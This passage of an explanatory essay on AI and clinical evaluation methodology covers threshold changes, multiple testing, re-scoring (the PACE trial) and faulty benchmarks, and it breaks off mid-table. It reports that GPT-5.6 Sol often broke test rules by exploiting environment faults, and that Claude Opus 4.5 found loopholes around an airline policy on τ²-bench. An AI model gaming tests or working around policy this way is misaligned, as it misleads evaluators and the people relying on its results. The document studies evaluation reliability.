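One remedy is to choose the criterion on half of the tasks and test the model on the other half, where any luck that influenced the choice is unlikely to recur. However, using fewer tasks makes the test noisier. The 70% model has a 7.9% chance of reaching a threshold of 80% on 50 tasks, compared with 1.6% on 100, so new tasks are better than a split if the evaluator can get them. Splitting also doesn't prevent the company from setting a low standard. If it looks at the first half and settles on a threshold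 of 70%, the 70% model has a 57% chance of passing on the second half.

An evaluator can also make each criterion stricter as the number of criteria grows. With five criteria, allowing each a false-pass rate of 1% keeps the total at or below 5%. This method, called the Bonferroni correction, is stricter than necessary when the criteria are correlated, and it requires an honest count of them. Simmons and colleagues rejected such corrections as a general solution because it is often unclear how many choices contributed to a finding. They argued that without an explicit rule for each combination of choices, the correction gives researchers another choice to exploit.

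Clinical researchers have a well-developed method for looking at results several times during a trial, because they want to stop early if a treatment clearly works, but each look is another chance of a false positive. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports that applying the usual 0.05 threshold at each look and stopping at the first significant difference produces false-positive rates above 8% with two looks and above 11% with four.

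*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) shows how a false pass can happen in a simulated trial of a useless treatment. When each group had 143 patients, 45 had recovered in one group and 29 in the other, a significant difference (P = 0.042). At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were so much larger that it was no longer significant (P = 0.212).

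Group-sequential designs solve this by setting a stricter threshold for each look in advance, so that the overall rate stays at 5%. The two best-known sets of thresholds are the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. Both use the z-score, the observed difference divided by its standard error. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets out the formulas. The Pocock boundary requires the same z-score, c, at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires c·√(K/k) at look k of K, with a different value of c, so it is very strict at first and then relaxes. For five evenly spaced looks, the P-value must be below these levels:

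| Share of the data collected | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 60% | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 80% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

The Pocock boundary makes it easier to stop early but requires stronger evidence at the final analysis. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary keeps the final threshold close to 0.05 and increases the maximum sample only slightly. In the A/B testing simulations, one extra look at the data raised that maximum from 500 to at most 519 per group.

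A later refinement, alpha spending, lets researchers vary the timing of the looks. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial that used alpha spending while testing a procedure for removing blood clots after a stroke. The researchers planned for 690 patients, with looks at 25%, 50% and 75% of the data. At the first look, after 174 patients, the P-value was 0.004, below the planned limit of 0.0125, and they stopped enrolling. An AI evaluator who runs tasks in batches could plan looks the same way.

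### Specification curves

When several criteria are defensible and there is no good reason to prefer one, an evaluator can report the result under all of them. One way to do this is with a specification curve, for which the evaluator lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs the analysis for every combination and plots the results in order of size.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) studied whether scaffolds make AI models less safe. It compared six models with and without three kinds of scaffold on four safety benchmarks, and scored 60,112 responses. A "map-reduce" scaffold splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately and combines the answers. A "multi-agent" scaffold has a second copy of the model criticise the first copy's answer. A "ReAct" scaffold lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools.

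The main curve covered 18 combinations: three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models, and two ways of treating answers that the grading program could not read. Map-reduce made the models significantly less safe in all 18. The multi-agent scaffold had a significant effect in 15, and ReAct had one in 12. Someone who chose the analysis late could have truthfully reported either that ReAct had a significant effect or that it did not. The choice would have mattered less to a reader who looked at effect size. In the main analysis, ReAct lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance as negligible, while map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points.

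Gringras also ran a wider curve of 384 combinations. Map-reduce appeared in 256 of them and significantly reduced safety in 233, so that finding is robust. The multi-agent result is not robust, because this scaffold slightly reduced safety in the main analysis but significantly improved it in 74.2% of the combinations in the wider curve.

A specification curve covers only the choices its author varies. Gringras had planned 1,000 to 2,000 combinations and listed 29 choices in advance, but varied three in the main curve and nine in the wider one. The grader was not among the three, although it strongly affected other results in the study. An earlier version of the paper had detected refusals with a keyword program instead of the AI judge named in the plan. Gringras compared the two on five exploratory findings, and the keyword program would have created, reversed or overstated four of them.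 In one case, the keyword program showed a 14.2-point fall for the model DeepSeek, while the AI judge showed a 3.6-point rise.

The 18 combinations use largely the same data, so getting significant results in 12 of them does not mean that ReAct has a two-in-three chance of being harmful.

### The Bayesian objection

Some statisticians would object to this whole way of counting errors. On the Bayesian view, the evidence in a set of data depends only on how probable the data are under each hypothesis, and the analyst's intentions are irrelevant. If the model repaired 72 of 100 programs, it did so whatever threshold the company had in mind. The likelihood ratio for a true rate of 70% against one of 80% is

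(0.7/0.8)^72 × (0.3/0.2)^28 ≈ 5.7.

The score therefore favours the lower rate by 5.7 to 1, whether the company set its threshold before the test, after it or never. A customer who knows the score can ignore the verdict and decide whether 72 is good enough.

The objection is correct about the score. Kaur makes a compatible point, that relabelling or aggregating a raw result can't increase the evidence it contains. But a customer who hears only that the model passed has much less evidence, and the probability of hearing this depends on how the company picked the rule. A pass favours the 80% model by 34 to 1 if the threshold was fixed at 80, by 1.8 to 1 if it was fixed at 70, and not at all if the company chose the threshold to fit the score. A Bayesian who knows only the verdict therefore has to consider how the threshold might have been chosen.

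A pass is weaker evidence when a company tries several criteria and publishes only its best result. Suppose a good model has an 80% chance of passing any one criterion and a bad model has a 5% chance. The good model is then 16 times as likely as the bad one to pass a single criterion named in advance. If the company tries five independent criteria and announces any pass, the good model is only 4.4 times as likely to get a pass, and with twenty criteria it is 1.6 times as likely.

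Simmons and colleagues considered Bayesian statistics as a remedy for flexible analysis and rejected it. They argued that it gives researchers a new set of analyses to try and requires further judgements, such as how plausible each hypothesis was before the data came in. A Bayesian reader can disregard the company's intentions only if the company also publishes the results it would rather leave out.

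## Re-scoring saved results against the original criterion

When an evaluator reports only the verdict under a new criterion, anyone who has the saved outputs can work out the verdict under the old one by re-scoring them. Re-scoring means applying a stated criterion again to the same outputs, without re-running the system. Because the outputs stay the same, any difference between the two verdicts comes from the criterion. Re-running the system instead tests whether it would produce similar outputs a second time.

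### The procedure

1. Find the earliest dated statement of the criterion. For a clinical trial this is usually a registry entry or a published protocol, which is also where the COMPare project started when it checked trial reports in medical journals. For an AI benchmark it may be an old version of the code or an archived web page. Write down all six parts of the criterion, and note any part that the statement leaves open.
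2. Establish when results became visible, and to whom. The date of the final analysis is not enough, because people who run a test often see averages or individual outputs long before then.
3. Obtain item-level outputs, meaning the answer to each task or each patient's replies, together with the marks. Nobody can re-score an average.
4. Freeze the outputs. Make a read-only copy and publish its cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file.
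5. Score the outputs under the new rule and check that the result matches the published figure. If it doesn't, find out why before going further, because the data or the code must differ from what the original team used. Then score the same outputs under the old rule.
6. Count the items that pass under both rules, only under the new one, only under the old one, and under neither.
7. Bound the effect of missing items. If s of n items succeeded and m have no saved output, the full score lies between s/n and (s + m)/n. If both limits fall on the same side of the threshold, the missing items can't change the verdict.
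8. Report both verdicts, along with every departure from the original rule that gaps in the data made necessary.

The counts in step 6 can show whether a change moved results in only one direction. In the earlier example, where the company with the program-repair model rereads only the model's failed repairs, eight repairs pass only under the new rule and none pass only under the old one. Epstein's correction to the Australian clinical benchmark moved marks in both directions.

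### Separating a changed grader from a changed system

A new score can differ from an old one because the system changed, the grader changed, or both did. To separate the two effects, an evaluator runs the new grader on a fixed set of old outputs. The old system produced these outputs, so any change in their score comes from the grader.

Suppose an old model scored 60% with the old grader, and a new model scored 72% with a new grader. The evaluator re-scores the old model's saved answers with the new grader and gets 68%. Of the 12-point rise, eight points (68 − 60) come from the grader and four (72 − 68) from the model.

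If the old grader still works, the evaluator should also use it to mark the new model's answers. Suppose it gives them 67%. The new model then leads by seven points under the old grader but only four under the new one, so the graders must mark some kind of answer differently, and one model must write that kind more often than the other. Someone has to read the answers that were marked differently to find out which grader is right. An AI grader may also mark the same answer differently from one run to the next, so the evaluator should run it several times to see how much of a change in score is noise.

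Graders can disappear, for example when a company retires the AI model that did the marking. If the old marks survive, the evaluator can still compare the two graders answer by answer. Suppose the old grader had passed 57 of the 68 old answers that the new grader passes, and 3 of the 32 that it fails. Applying the same proportions to the new model's 72 passes and 28 failures gives an estimate of what the old grader would have awarded:

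72 × 57/68 + 28 × 3/32 ≈ 63.

This estimate is four points below the old grader's actual score of 67% in the example. It assumes that the graders disagree about the new model's answers in the same way as about the old model's, and here they don't. If the old grader's instructions survive, it is better to give them to a similar AI model and test this replacement on answers whose old marks are known. If neither the marks nor the grader survives, nobody can recover the old verdict, and the evaluator should not present the old and new scores as comparable.

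### Two definitions of recovery in the PACE trial

The PACE trial, a British study of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, is an unusually well-documented case of re-scoring. Chronic fatigue syndrome, also known as ME/CFS, is a disabling illness of unknown cause. The investigators recruited 641 patients between 2005 and 2008 and assigned them at random to four groups. Every patient received specialist medical care, and one group received nothing else. The other groups each received one additional therapy, with up to 15 sessions:

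- cognitive behaviour therapy (CBT), which encouraged patients to try new ways of thinking about the illness and coping with it;
- graded exercise therapy, a planned and gradual increase in physical activity;
- adaptive pacing therapy, which taught patients to match their activity to the energy they had.

The final assessment came 52 weeks after patients joined. Patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own fatigue and physical function.

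White, Sharpe and colleagues published *Protocol for the PACE trial* (2007) while recruitment was under way. It included a definition of recovery, which was a secondary outcome. *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* (White, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2013) reported recovery rates under a different definition. Both definitions required a patient to meet four conditions.

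| Measure | Protocol, 2007 | Recovery paper, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue (11 questions) | Worse than usual on at most 3 questions | At most 18 points out of 33 |
| Physical function (0 to 100, higher is better) | At least 85 | At least 60 |
| Patient's rating of overall change in health | "Very much better" | "Very much better" or "much better" |
| Diagnosis | No longer meets any of three definitions of the illness | No longer meets the definition used for entry to the trial |

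The most disputed change is to the threshold for physical function, which is scored from ten questions about activities such as walking 100 metres. Patients could join the trial only if they scored 65 or less, so a patient could join with a score of 65, get worse, finish with 60 and meet the new threshold. That patient would still have needed to meet the other three conditions to count as recovered.

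The two fatigue thresholds are based on the same answers, scored differently. For each question, patients chose "less than usual", "no more than usual", "more than usual" or "much more than usual". The protocol scored these as 0, 0, 1 and 1, while the 2013 paper scored them as 0, 1, 2 and 3. A patient who answered "more than usual" to seven questions and "no more than usual" to the other four would score 18 on the new scale and meet the new threshold. The same answers would score 7 on the old scale, which was high enough to qualify for the trial.

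Re-scoring needs item-level data because totals can't be converted between the two scales. A total of 18 on the new scale, for example, can correspond to anything from 4 to 9 on the old one.

Comparing the two papers shows that the new definition was looser on every measure. A patient who met the protocol's fatigue threshold could score at most 17 on the new scale (3 × 3 + 8 × 1), so everyone who met the old definition of recovery would also meet the new one. Finding out how many more patients met the new definition required the data.

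### How outsiders obtained the data

According to Eliot Smith (2016), in *Tribunal orders release of PACE Trial data*, Alem Matthees, a patient in Australia, asked Queen Mary University of London for some of the trial data in March 2014 under the UK's Freedom of Information Act. The university refused, and Matthees complained to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In October 2015, the ICO found that the university had wrongly applied all four exemptions it relied on, and gave it 35 days to disclose the data (ICO, 2015).

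The university appealed. A tribunal heard the case in April 2016 and dismissed the appeal that August. Much depended on whether the data were sufficiently anonymous, according to *University ordered to disclose clinical trial data to a third party*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The university released the data on 9 September 2016, two and a half years after the request.

Matthees had asked for as few variables as possible to improve his request's chances of success. As a result, the data covered only one of the three definitions of the illness and did not show which clinic had treated each patient.

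### Recovery rates under both definitions

Matthees and four co-authors, including two professors of statistics, published their results within two weeks in Virology Blog's *No ‘Recovery’ in PACE Trial, New Analysis Finds*. They reproduced the published rates using the 2013 definition, which confirmed that they were using the data correctly. They also applied the protocol's thresholds. The table's patient counts under the protocol's definition are calculated from their percentages and a group size of about 160.

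| Group | Recovered, 2013 definition | Recovered, protocol's definition | Recovered only under the 2013 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBT | 22% (32 of 143) | 6.8% (11 patients) | 21 patients |
| Graded exercise | 22% (32 of 143) | 4.4% (7 patients) | 25 patients |
| Adaptive pacing | 8% (12 of 149) | 1.9% (3 patients) | 9 patients |
| Medical care alone | 7% (11 of 150) | 3.1% (5 patients) | 6 patients |

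Matthees and his co-authors concluded that the new definition had inflated the recovery rates about fourfold on average. That is slightly too high, because the investigators left patients with missing data out of their percentages, while the re-analysis counted them as not recovered. In total, 87 patients recovered under the 2013 definition and 26 under the protocol's, a ratio of 3.3. Seven of the 87 still had a physical function score low enough to join the trial.

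Missing data can't explain the gap. Even if every patient with missing data in the CBT and graded exercise groups had recovered, the recovery rates under the protocol's definition would be about 18% and 15%, still below the published 22%. The two definitions of the illness left out of the re-scoring matter even less. In a fuller re-analysis, *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*, Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues (2018) calculated that applying them would remove at most three more patients from each of those groups, and none from the group given medical care alone.

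The investigators' claim that more than a fifth of patients recovered after CBT or graded exercise therefore depends entirely on the new definition. Their claim that these therapies made recovery more likely depends on it somewhat less. Under the 2013 definition, the odds of recovery were about 3.7 times as high with either therapy as with medical care alone, a highly significant difference. Under the protocol's definition, recovery rates were still higher with the two therapies, but the differences between the four groups were not statistically significant (P = 0.14).

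With so few recoveries, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Matthees and his co-authors calculated that if the recovery rate with medical care alone was 3%, CBT would have needed a true rate of about 12% for the trial to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The re-analysis therefore removes the evidence that the therapies lead to recovery, without proving that they don't. Matthees and his co-authors argue that an effect too small to detect in groups of 160 can't be substantial, which is a reasonable argument against an effect as large as the one the investigators had reported.

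Wilshire and colleagues also re-scored improvement, a less demanding outcome than recovery. Under the protocol's definition, 20% of patients improved with CBT, 21% with graded exercise and 10% with medical care alone. The trial's main report, published in 2011, used a looser definition and gave rates of 59%, 61% and 45%. The investigators had already calculated similar rates under the protocol's definition and posted them online the day before they released the data.

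The two sides disagree about significance. The P-values for CBT and graded exercise against medical care alone were 0.015 and 0.010. Wilshire and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction for the six comparisons listed in the protocol, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.008, so neither result was significant. The investigators think a correction for two comparisons is appropriate, which would put the threshold at 0.025 and make both results significant. The protocol lists the comparisons but does not specify a correction, so even someone following it has to choose one after the results are known.

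### The dispute over timing and justification

The investigators maintain that they changed the definition of recovery before they analysed recovery, and for that reason they call the new criteria "pre-specified" on the trial's official web page, Queen Mary University of London's *PACE Trial*. But recovery combines several measures, and they knew the results for some of them well before they published the recovery rates.

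| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2007 | The investigators publish the protocol |
| March 2010 | The university announces that data collection for the one-year follow-up is complete |
| May 2010 | The trial's steering committee approves a detailed analysis plan |
| February 2011 | The investigators publish each group's fatigue and physical function scores |
| January 2013 | The investigators publish recovery rates under the new definition |

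Walwyn, Potts and colleagues (2013) later published the May 2010 plan in *A randomised trial of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise*, and it does not list recovery as an outcome. Wilshire and colleagues found no document from before the recovery paper that contained the new definition of recovery, and no published evidence that the steering committee had approved it. If the investigators settled on the definition after February 2011, they already knew how the groups compared on two of its four measures, even if nobody had yet counted the recoveries.

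Someone asked the university about the timing of the change. The university refused the request as vexatious, the regulator upheld the refusal (ICO, *Queen Mary University of London*, 2015), and the date is still unknown.

The investigators gave a reason for each new threshold. For fatigue, they cited a new and much larger survey of the general population, which found a mean score of 14.2 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 4.6. They counted anyone no more than one standard deviation above the mean as normal, which gives a limit of 18. For physical function, they argued that about half of working-age adults would fail the old threshold of 85. They subtracted the population's standard deviation of 24 from its mean of 84 to get a new threshold of 60. They accepted a rating of "much better" because they thought it showed that a patient was in the process of recovering.

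The argument for the physical function threshold is weak. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean works reasonably well when scores follow a bell curve, where about a sixth of scores fall below that point. Physical function scores don't, because most healthy people score close to 100 while some elderly and ill people score very low. Those low scores pull down the mean and increase the standard deviation. One standard deviation above the mean would be 108, but the scale stops at 100. Wilshire and two of her co-authors had earlier excluded very old and chronically ill people from the comparison, which if anything made the normal range narrower.

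The population figures for physical function also date from 1999, eight years before the protocol, so they were not new evidence. In the protocol, the investigators had put one standard deviation below the mean at a score of about 70, which is above the highest score allowed for joining the trial. The new fatigue threshold is easier to defend because the survey behind it was new.

Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019), in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, defended the new definition without disputing the re-scored rates. They argued that recovery has no generally accepted definition, that the original thresholds were very high, and that the published rates fit earlier research and their own clinical experience better. They also pointed out that even under the protocol's definition, recovery was about twice as common with CBT or graded exercise as with the other two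 treatments.

Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder fail to restore confidence in the PACE trial findings*, replied that researchers shouldn't loosen a definition because the results differ from what they expected, since a trial is meant to test those expectations. They argued that a protocol should be a contract that researchers break only in extremely unusual circumstances, and that the investigators instead treat it as a preliminary plan they can improve. Wilshire and colleagues had already argued that if two definitions are equally good, researchers should use the one they chose before they knew the results.

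The critics have the stronger argument, because the investigators could have reported both sets of rates and let readers choose. Their paper disclosed and explained the new thresholds but left out the rates under the old ones. The investigators deserve credit for publishing the protocol, since no regulation required it and outsiders could not have re-scored the trial without it. The UK's Health Research Authority later praised the trial's transparency and found no regulatory concerns. The change clearly made recovery easier to reach, but whether it was a post-hoc relaxation depends on when it was made, and that date is missing.

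### One set of runs, three time horizons

Re-scoring can also show that a result depends so heavily on the scoring rule that no single figure is trustworthy. In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that reported the model's "time horizon" under three scoring rules.

A time horizon measures how long a task a model can handle. The length of a task is the time that a skilled person needs to complete it, which may be very different from the time the model takes. Models usually do worse on longer tasks, so evaluators fit a curve to the successes and failures and find the length at which the model would succeed half the time. A standard form of the curve is

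P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%.

If the curve is shallow, marking a few long tasks differently can change the time horizon a lot. With β = 0.6, a model that succeeds on 40% of 16-hour tasks has a time horizon of about 8 hours. If a different marking rule raises that success rate to 60%, the time horizon becomes about 31 hours.

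GPT-5.6 Sol often broke the rules of the test by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. METR detected this more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. An evaluator has to decide how to count such attempts. Suppose a model solves three of ten tasks properly, fails three and breaks the rules on four. Its score is 30% if the four count as failures, 50% if the evaluator excludes them (3 of 6), and 70% if they count as successes.

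METR's results for the real model varied far more.

| Treatment of rule-breaking attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable |

These figures range from less than a third of a 40-hour working week to almost seven such weeks. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, because the result depended so much on how METR detected and treated the rule-breaking.

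Each scoring rule has a weakness. Counting an attempt that broke the task's rules as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks that were especially informative, which is why the interval is so wide. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model breaks the rules, so the test conditions may have influenced all three figures.

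Reporting only the 11.3 hours from METR's standard method would have been misleading, even though the method was fixed in advance. In a rule-out test, counting the attempts as failures is also the most lenient of the three options, because it gives the lowest estimate of what the model can do. Publishing all three figures let readers see how much the estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts.

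METR still reached a conclusion about safety, using other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

### Inference without the outputs

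Matthees waited two and a half years for the PACE data, and outsiders may never get the outputs of a commercial AI evaluation. They can still look for signs that someone changed the criterion.

One sign of a changed criterion is a changed number of tasks. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it used 477 of 500 programming problems, but a percentage can sometimes reveal such a change without a footnote, because a whole number of successes can produce only certain percentages. GPT-5's score of 74.9% can't come from a single run on all 500 problems, where 374 successes make 74.8% and 375 make 75.0%, or from a single run on 477, where 357 make 74.8% and 358 make 75.1%. This shows that a simple description of the test is incomplete, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing, since OpenAI may have averaged several runs.

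Version mismatches are another sign. A company may compare its new model's score on the current version of a benchmark with a rival's score on an older one, or publish a score without naming the version. Readers can check release dates and version histories to see whether the tasks, time limits or grader changed between versions. The explanation is often harmless, since the rival's model may have come out before the new version existed and nobody paid to test it again.

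Scores that bunch just above a threshold can also be suspicious. If a threshold has no influence on what companies report, scores very close to it should fall above and below it about equally often. Suppose 20 published scores lie within one point of a threshold and 18 of them are above it. If each were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of at least 18 above would be about 1 in 5,000. But the scores might also bunch because companies improve a system until it passes and then stop, or publish only their passes. And since bunching is a pattern in a group of results, you can't tell from it which of the 18 would have failed under the original criterion.

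These signs are weaker evidence than re-scoring because they also appear when nobody has relaxed a criterion. If a changed task count were twice as common in reports with a relaxed criterion as in other reports, finding one would only double the odds that the criterion was relaxed. The signs also don't show how much a change mattered. Before 2016, readers of the two PACE papers could tell that the new definition of recovery was looser, but they couldn't tell whether the protocol's definition would have lowered the number of recoveries with CBT from 32 to 31 or to 11.

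A refusal to release outputs is not strong evidence that an evaluator loosened the criterion. Hospitals have to protect patients' privacy, and benchmark developers keep questions secret so that AI companies can't train models on the answers. An evaluator with such a reason can still publish the score under the original criterion, since the score doesn't reveal patient records or test questions.

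## Correcting a faulty test after the scores are in

Re-scoring shows how much a change in the criterion affected a verdict, but not whether the change was justified. Some late changes are justified because answer keys contain mistakes and automated graders reject good work. Often nobody notices these faults until strong models do unexpectedly badly on particular tasks.

### Faults that the results exposed

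SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems that companies cite in launch announcements, is a corrected version of an older benchmark. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems from the original and kept 500 that looked sound. In the six months to early 2026, the record score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to the models' limits or to flaws in the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs.

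They found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%), or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. In 49 of them, the tests required details that the problem description left out. For example, one set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another 26 had tests for features beyond those described. In one of these, the description covers one bug but the tests check for three.

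A model that failed all 82 problems could score at most 83.6%, not far above the record. But a later model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning showed that it remembered the required detail from the software's release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation less than five months later. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports its audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, while a separate review, with five engineers on each task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. It withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, in the week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The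 Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

A model could still pass a task classed as broken. The best score on the public tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents.

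Answer keys can also be wrong. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 12 models from three companies 5,406 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. On 69 of the questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and the key had a different one. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that the key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve, and that the models were right in 61 of them. An earlier expert review had dealt with 34 of the 63 errors but had not covered the questions with the other 29.

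The 63 wrong keys are 1.2% of the questions tested. The ratio of 63 to 69 measures how reliably unanimous disagreement signals a wrong key, and has little to do with how faulty MMLU is. Correcting the keys would not change the ranking of the 12 models, since each would gain the same 61 answers, or about 1.1 points.

Other faults affect models unequally. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, cite DeepSeek-R1, which ranked third from the bottom on the school mathematics test GSM8K but rose to second after the test was revised. About 5% of the questions had been invalid. The Stanford researchers also found that an automated grader for GSM8K accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", which penalises models that write out the cents.

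They looked for such faults with a method from educational testing. If a total score sums up a model's ability, the chance that a model with ability θ solves a question of difficulty z is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z)).

A better model should have a better chance on every question, so models that solve one question should also tend to solve the others. A question that weak models solve more often than strong ones breaks this pattern and should be checked. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions on each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where they found the most faults, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) were faulty. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) presents 84% as the result for all nine, which overstates the overall rate. According to the same article, benchmark developers mostly agree that tests need better upkeep but are reluctant to commit to it.

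### What an audit of failures misses

An audit that covers only failures, like the software company's rereading of its 28 failed repairs, can find correct answers that were marked wrong, but it will miss incorrect answers that passed. It can therefore only raise the score of the model whose failures prompted the check.

Suppose a grader rejects 25% of correct answers and accepts 10% of incorrect ones. Two models each take a test of 100 tasks.

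| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 20 |
| Correct answers that pass | 45 | 15 |
| Incorrect answers that pass | 4 | 8 |
| Reported score | 49 | 23 |
| Score after an audit of failures only | 64 | 28 |
| Score after an audit of passes only | 45 | 15 |
| Score after an audit of both | 60 | 20 |

Every correction in both audits was right, but the audit of failures left both models' scores too high. The stronger model's score is now closer to its true score, but if the threshold is 62, the model passes when it should narrowly fail. The weaker model's score was three points too high before the audit and is eight points too high after it.

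These error rates are realistic. The company Datacurve drew 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had an AI judge decide whether each attempt solved the problem, regardless of its benchmark result. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the benchmark's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. The two errors cancel out for a model whose true success rate p satisfies 0.24p = 0.085(1 − p), which gives about 26%. If the error rates are the same for all models, the benchmark understates the success rate of models above that level and overstates it for models below. The exact figure is uncertain because thirty tasks is a small sample and the AI judge will have made mistakes too.

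An audit can also be one-sided because it checks only passes. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of the software in SWE-bench Verified reviewed fixes written by AI models. METR sent them only fixes that had passed the automated tests and counted all the others as failures. That assumes the tests never reject a good fix, which METR considered fairly reasonable, although OpenAI had published evidence against it two weeks earlier. METR's review could find only bad fixes that the tests accepted, while OpenAI's audit, which looked at problems in the same benchmark that a model often failed, could find only good fixes that the tests rejected.

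Yue and Vance measured how many known errors their method misses. Experts had already corrected the keys to 85 of the questions, and all 12 models opposed the old key on only 34 of them, so looking for unanimous opposition would have missed the other 51, or 60%. On at least some of those 51, a model probably got credit for giving the key's wrong answer. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which reports the expert review, suggests that models matching a wrong key may have memorised the test. Its estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain some error comes from a random sample across the subjects, so it does not depend on which questions models fail.

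A balanced audit draws at random from both the passes and the failures, and the auditor knows neither the mark nor which model wrote the answer. If P answers passed and F failed, the corrected score is

score + F × (share of sampled failures that were right) − P × (share of sampled passes that were wrong).

For the stronger model above, an auditor might check 20 of the 51 failures and find six right answers, then check 20 of the 49 passes and find two wrong ones. The estimated score is 49 + 51 × 0.30 − 49 × 0.10 ≈ 59, close to the true 60. With samples this small, though, the estimate could easily be off by five points.

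*From Small to Large* (2026) comes close to this design in an audit of medical exam questions. An AI auditor judged the answer keys of 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all 12 models had missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all 12 had solved. It saw the questions in mixed order, without the models' answers, and worked out its own answer before rating the key. A second AI reviewer, told to defend the key, overturned only 11 of the 136 objections. Removing the 125 questions whose objections stood raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed the ranking. The 60 solved questions are a small sample for finding wrong answers that were marked right, but including them makes it possible to find some.

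| Audit | Items examined | Errors it could find |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | Problems that o3 often failed | Mainly right answers marked wrong |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | Tasks flagged by a filter that read the instructions, tests and model attempts | Both kinds, but only in flagged tasks |
| METR, SWE-bench Verified | Passes only | Wrong answers marked right |
| Datacurve, SWE-Bench Pro | Random tasks, all attempts | Both kinds |
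| Yue and Vance, MMLU | Questions on which 12 models agreed against the key | Right answers marked wrong |
| *Are We Done with MMLU?* | Random sample across subjects | Both kinds |
| Truong and colleagues, nine benchmarks | Questions with odd patterns of success | Both kinds, except on questions that every model solves or every model fails |
| *From Small to Large* | Disputed and missed questions, plus 60 solved by all | Both kinds |

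### The airline tasks in τ²-bench

When an answer key is wrong, an expert can usually identify the right answer. The airline part of the customer service benchmark τ²-bench is harder to correct because reasonable people disagree about whether the rejected answers were right.

The model plays an airline employee and must follow a written policy that forbids changing flights on basic economy tickets, the cheapest kind. The original version of the test, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), graded each conversation by comparing the airline's final database with one expected state. When a customer asked to change a basic economy flight, the expected state was usually an unchanged booking.

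Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes two ways the model found around the rule. It either cancelled the ticket and made a new booking, or upgraded the passenger to a higher cabin and then changed the flight. The policy allows the upgrade, and it allows flight changes in the higher cabin. The model could then move the passenger back down. The grader marked these conversations as failures. Anthropic corrected the airline tasks to deal with the loopholes and several other faults, and published the scores from both versions.

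| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
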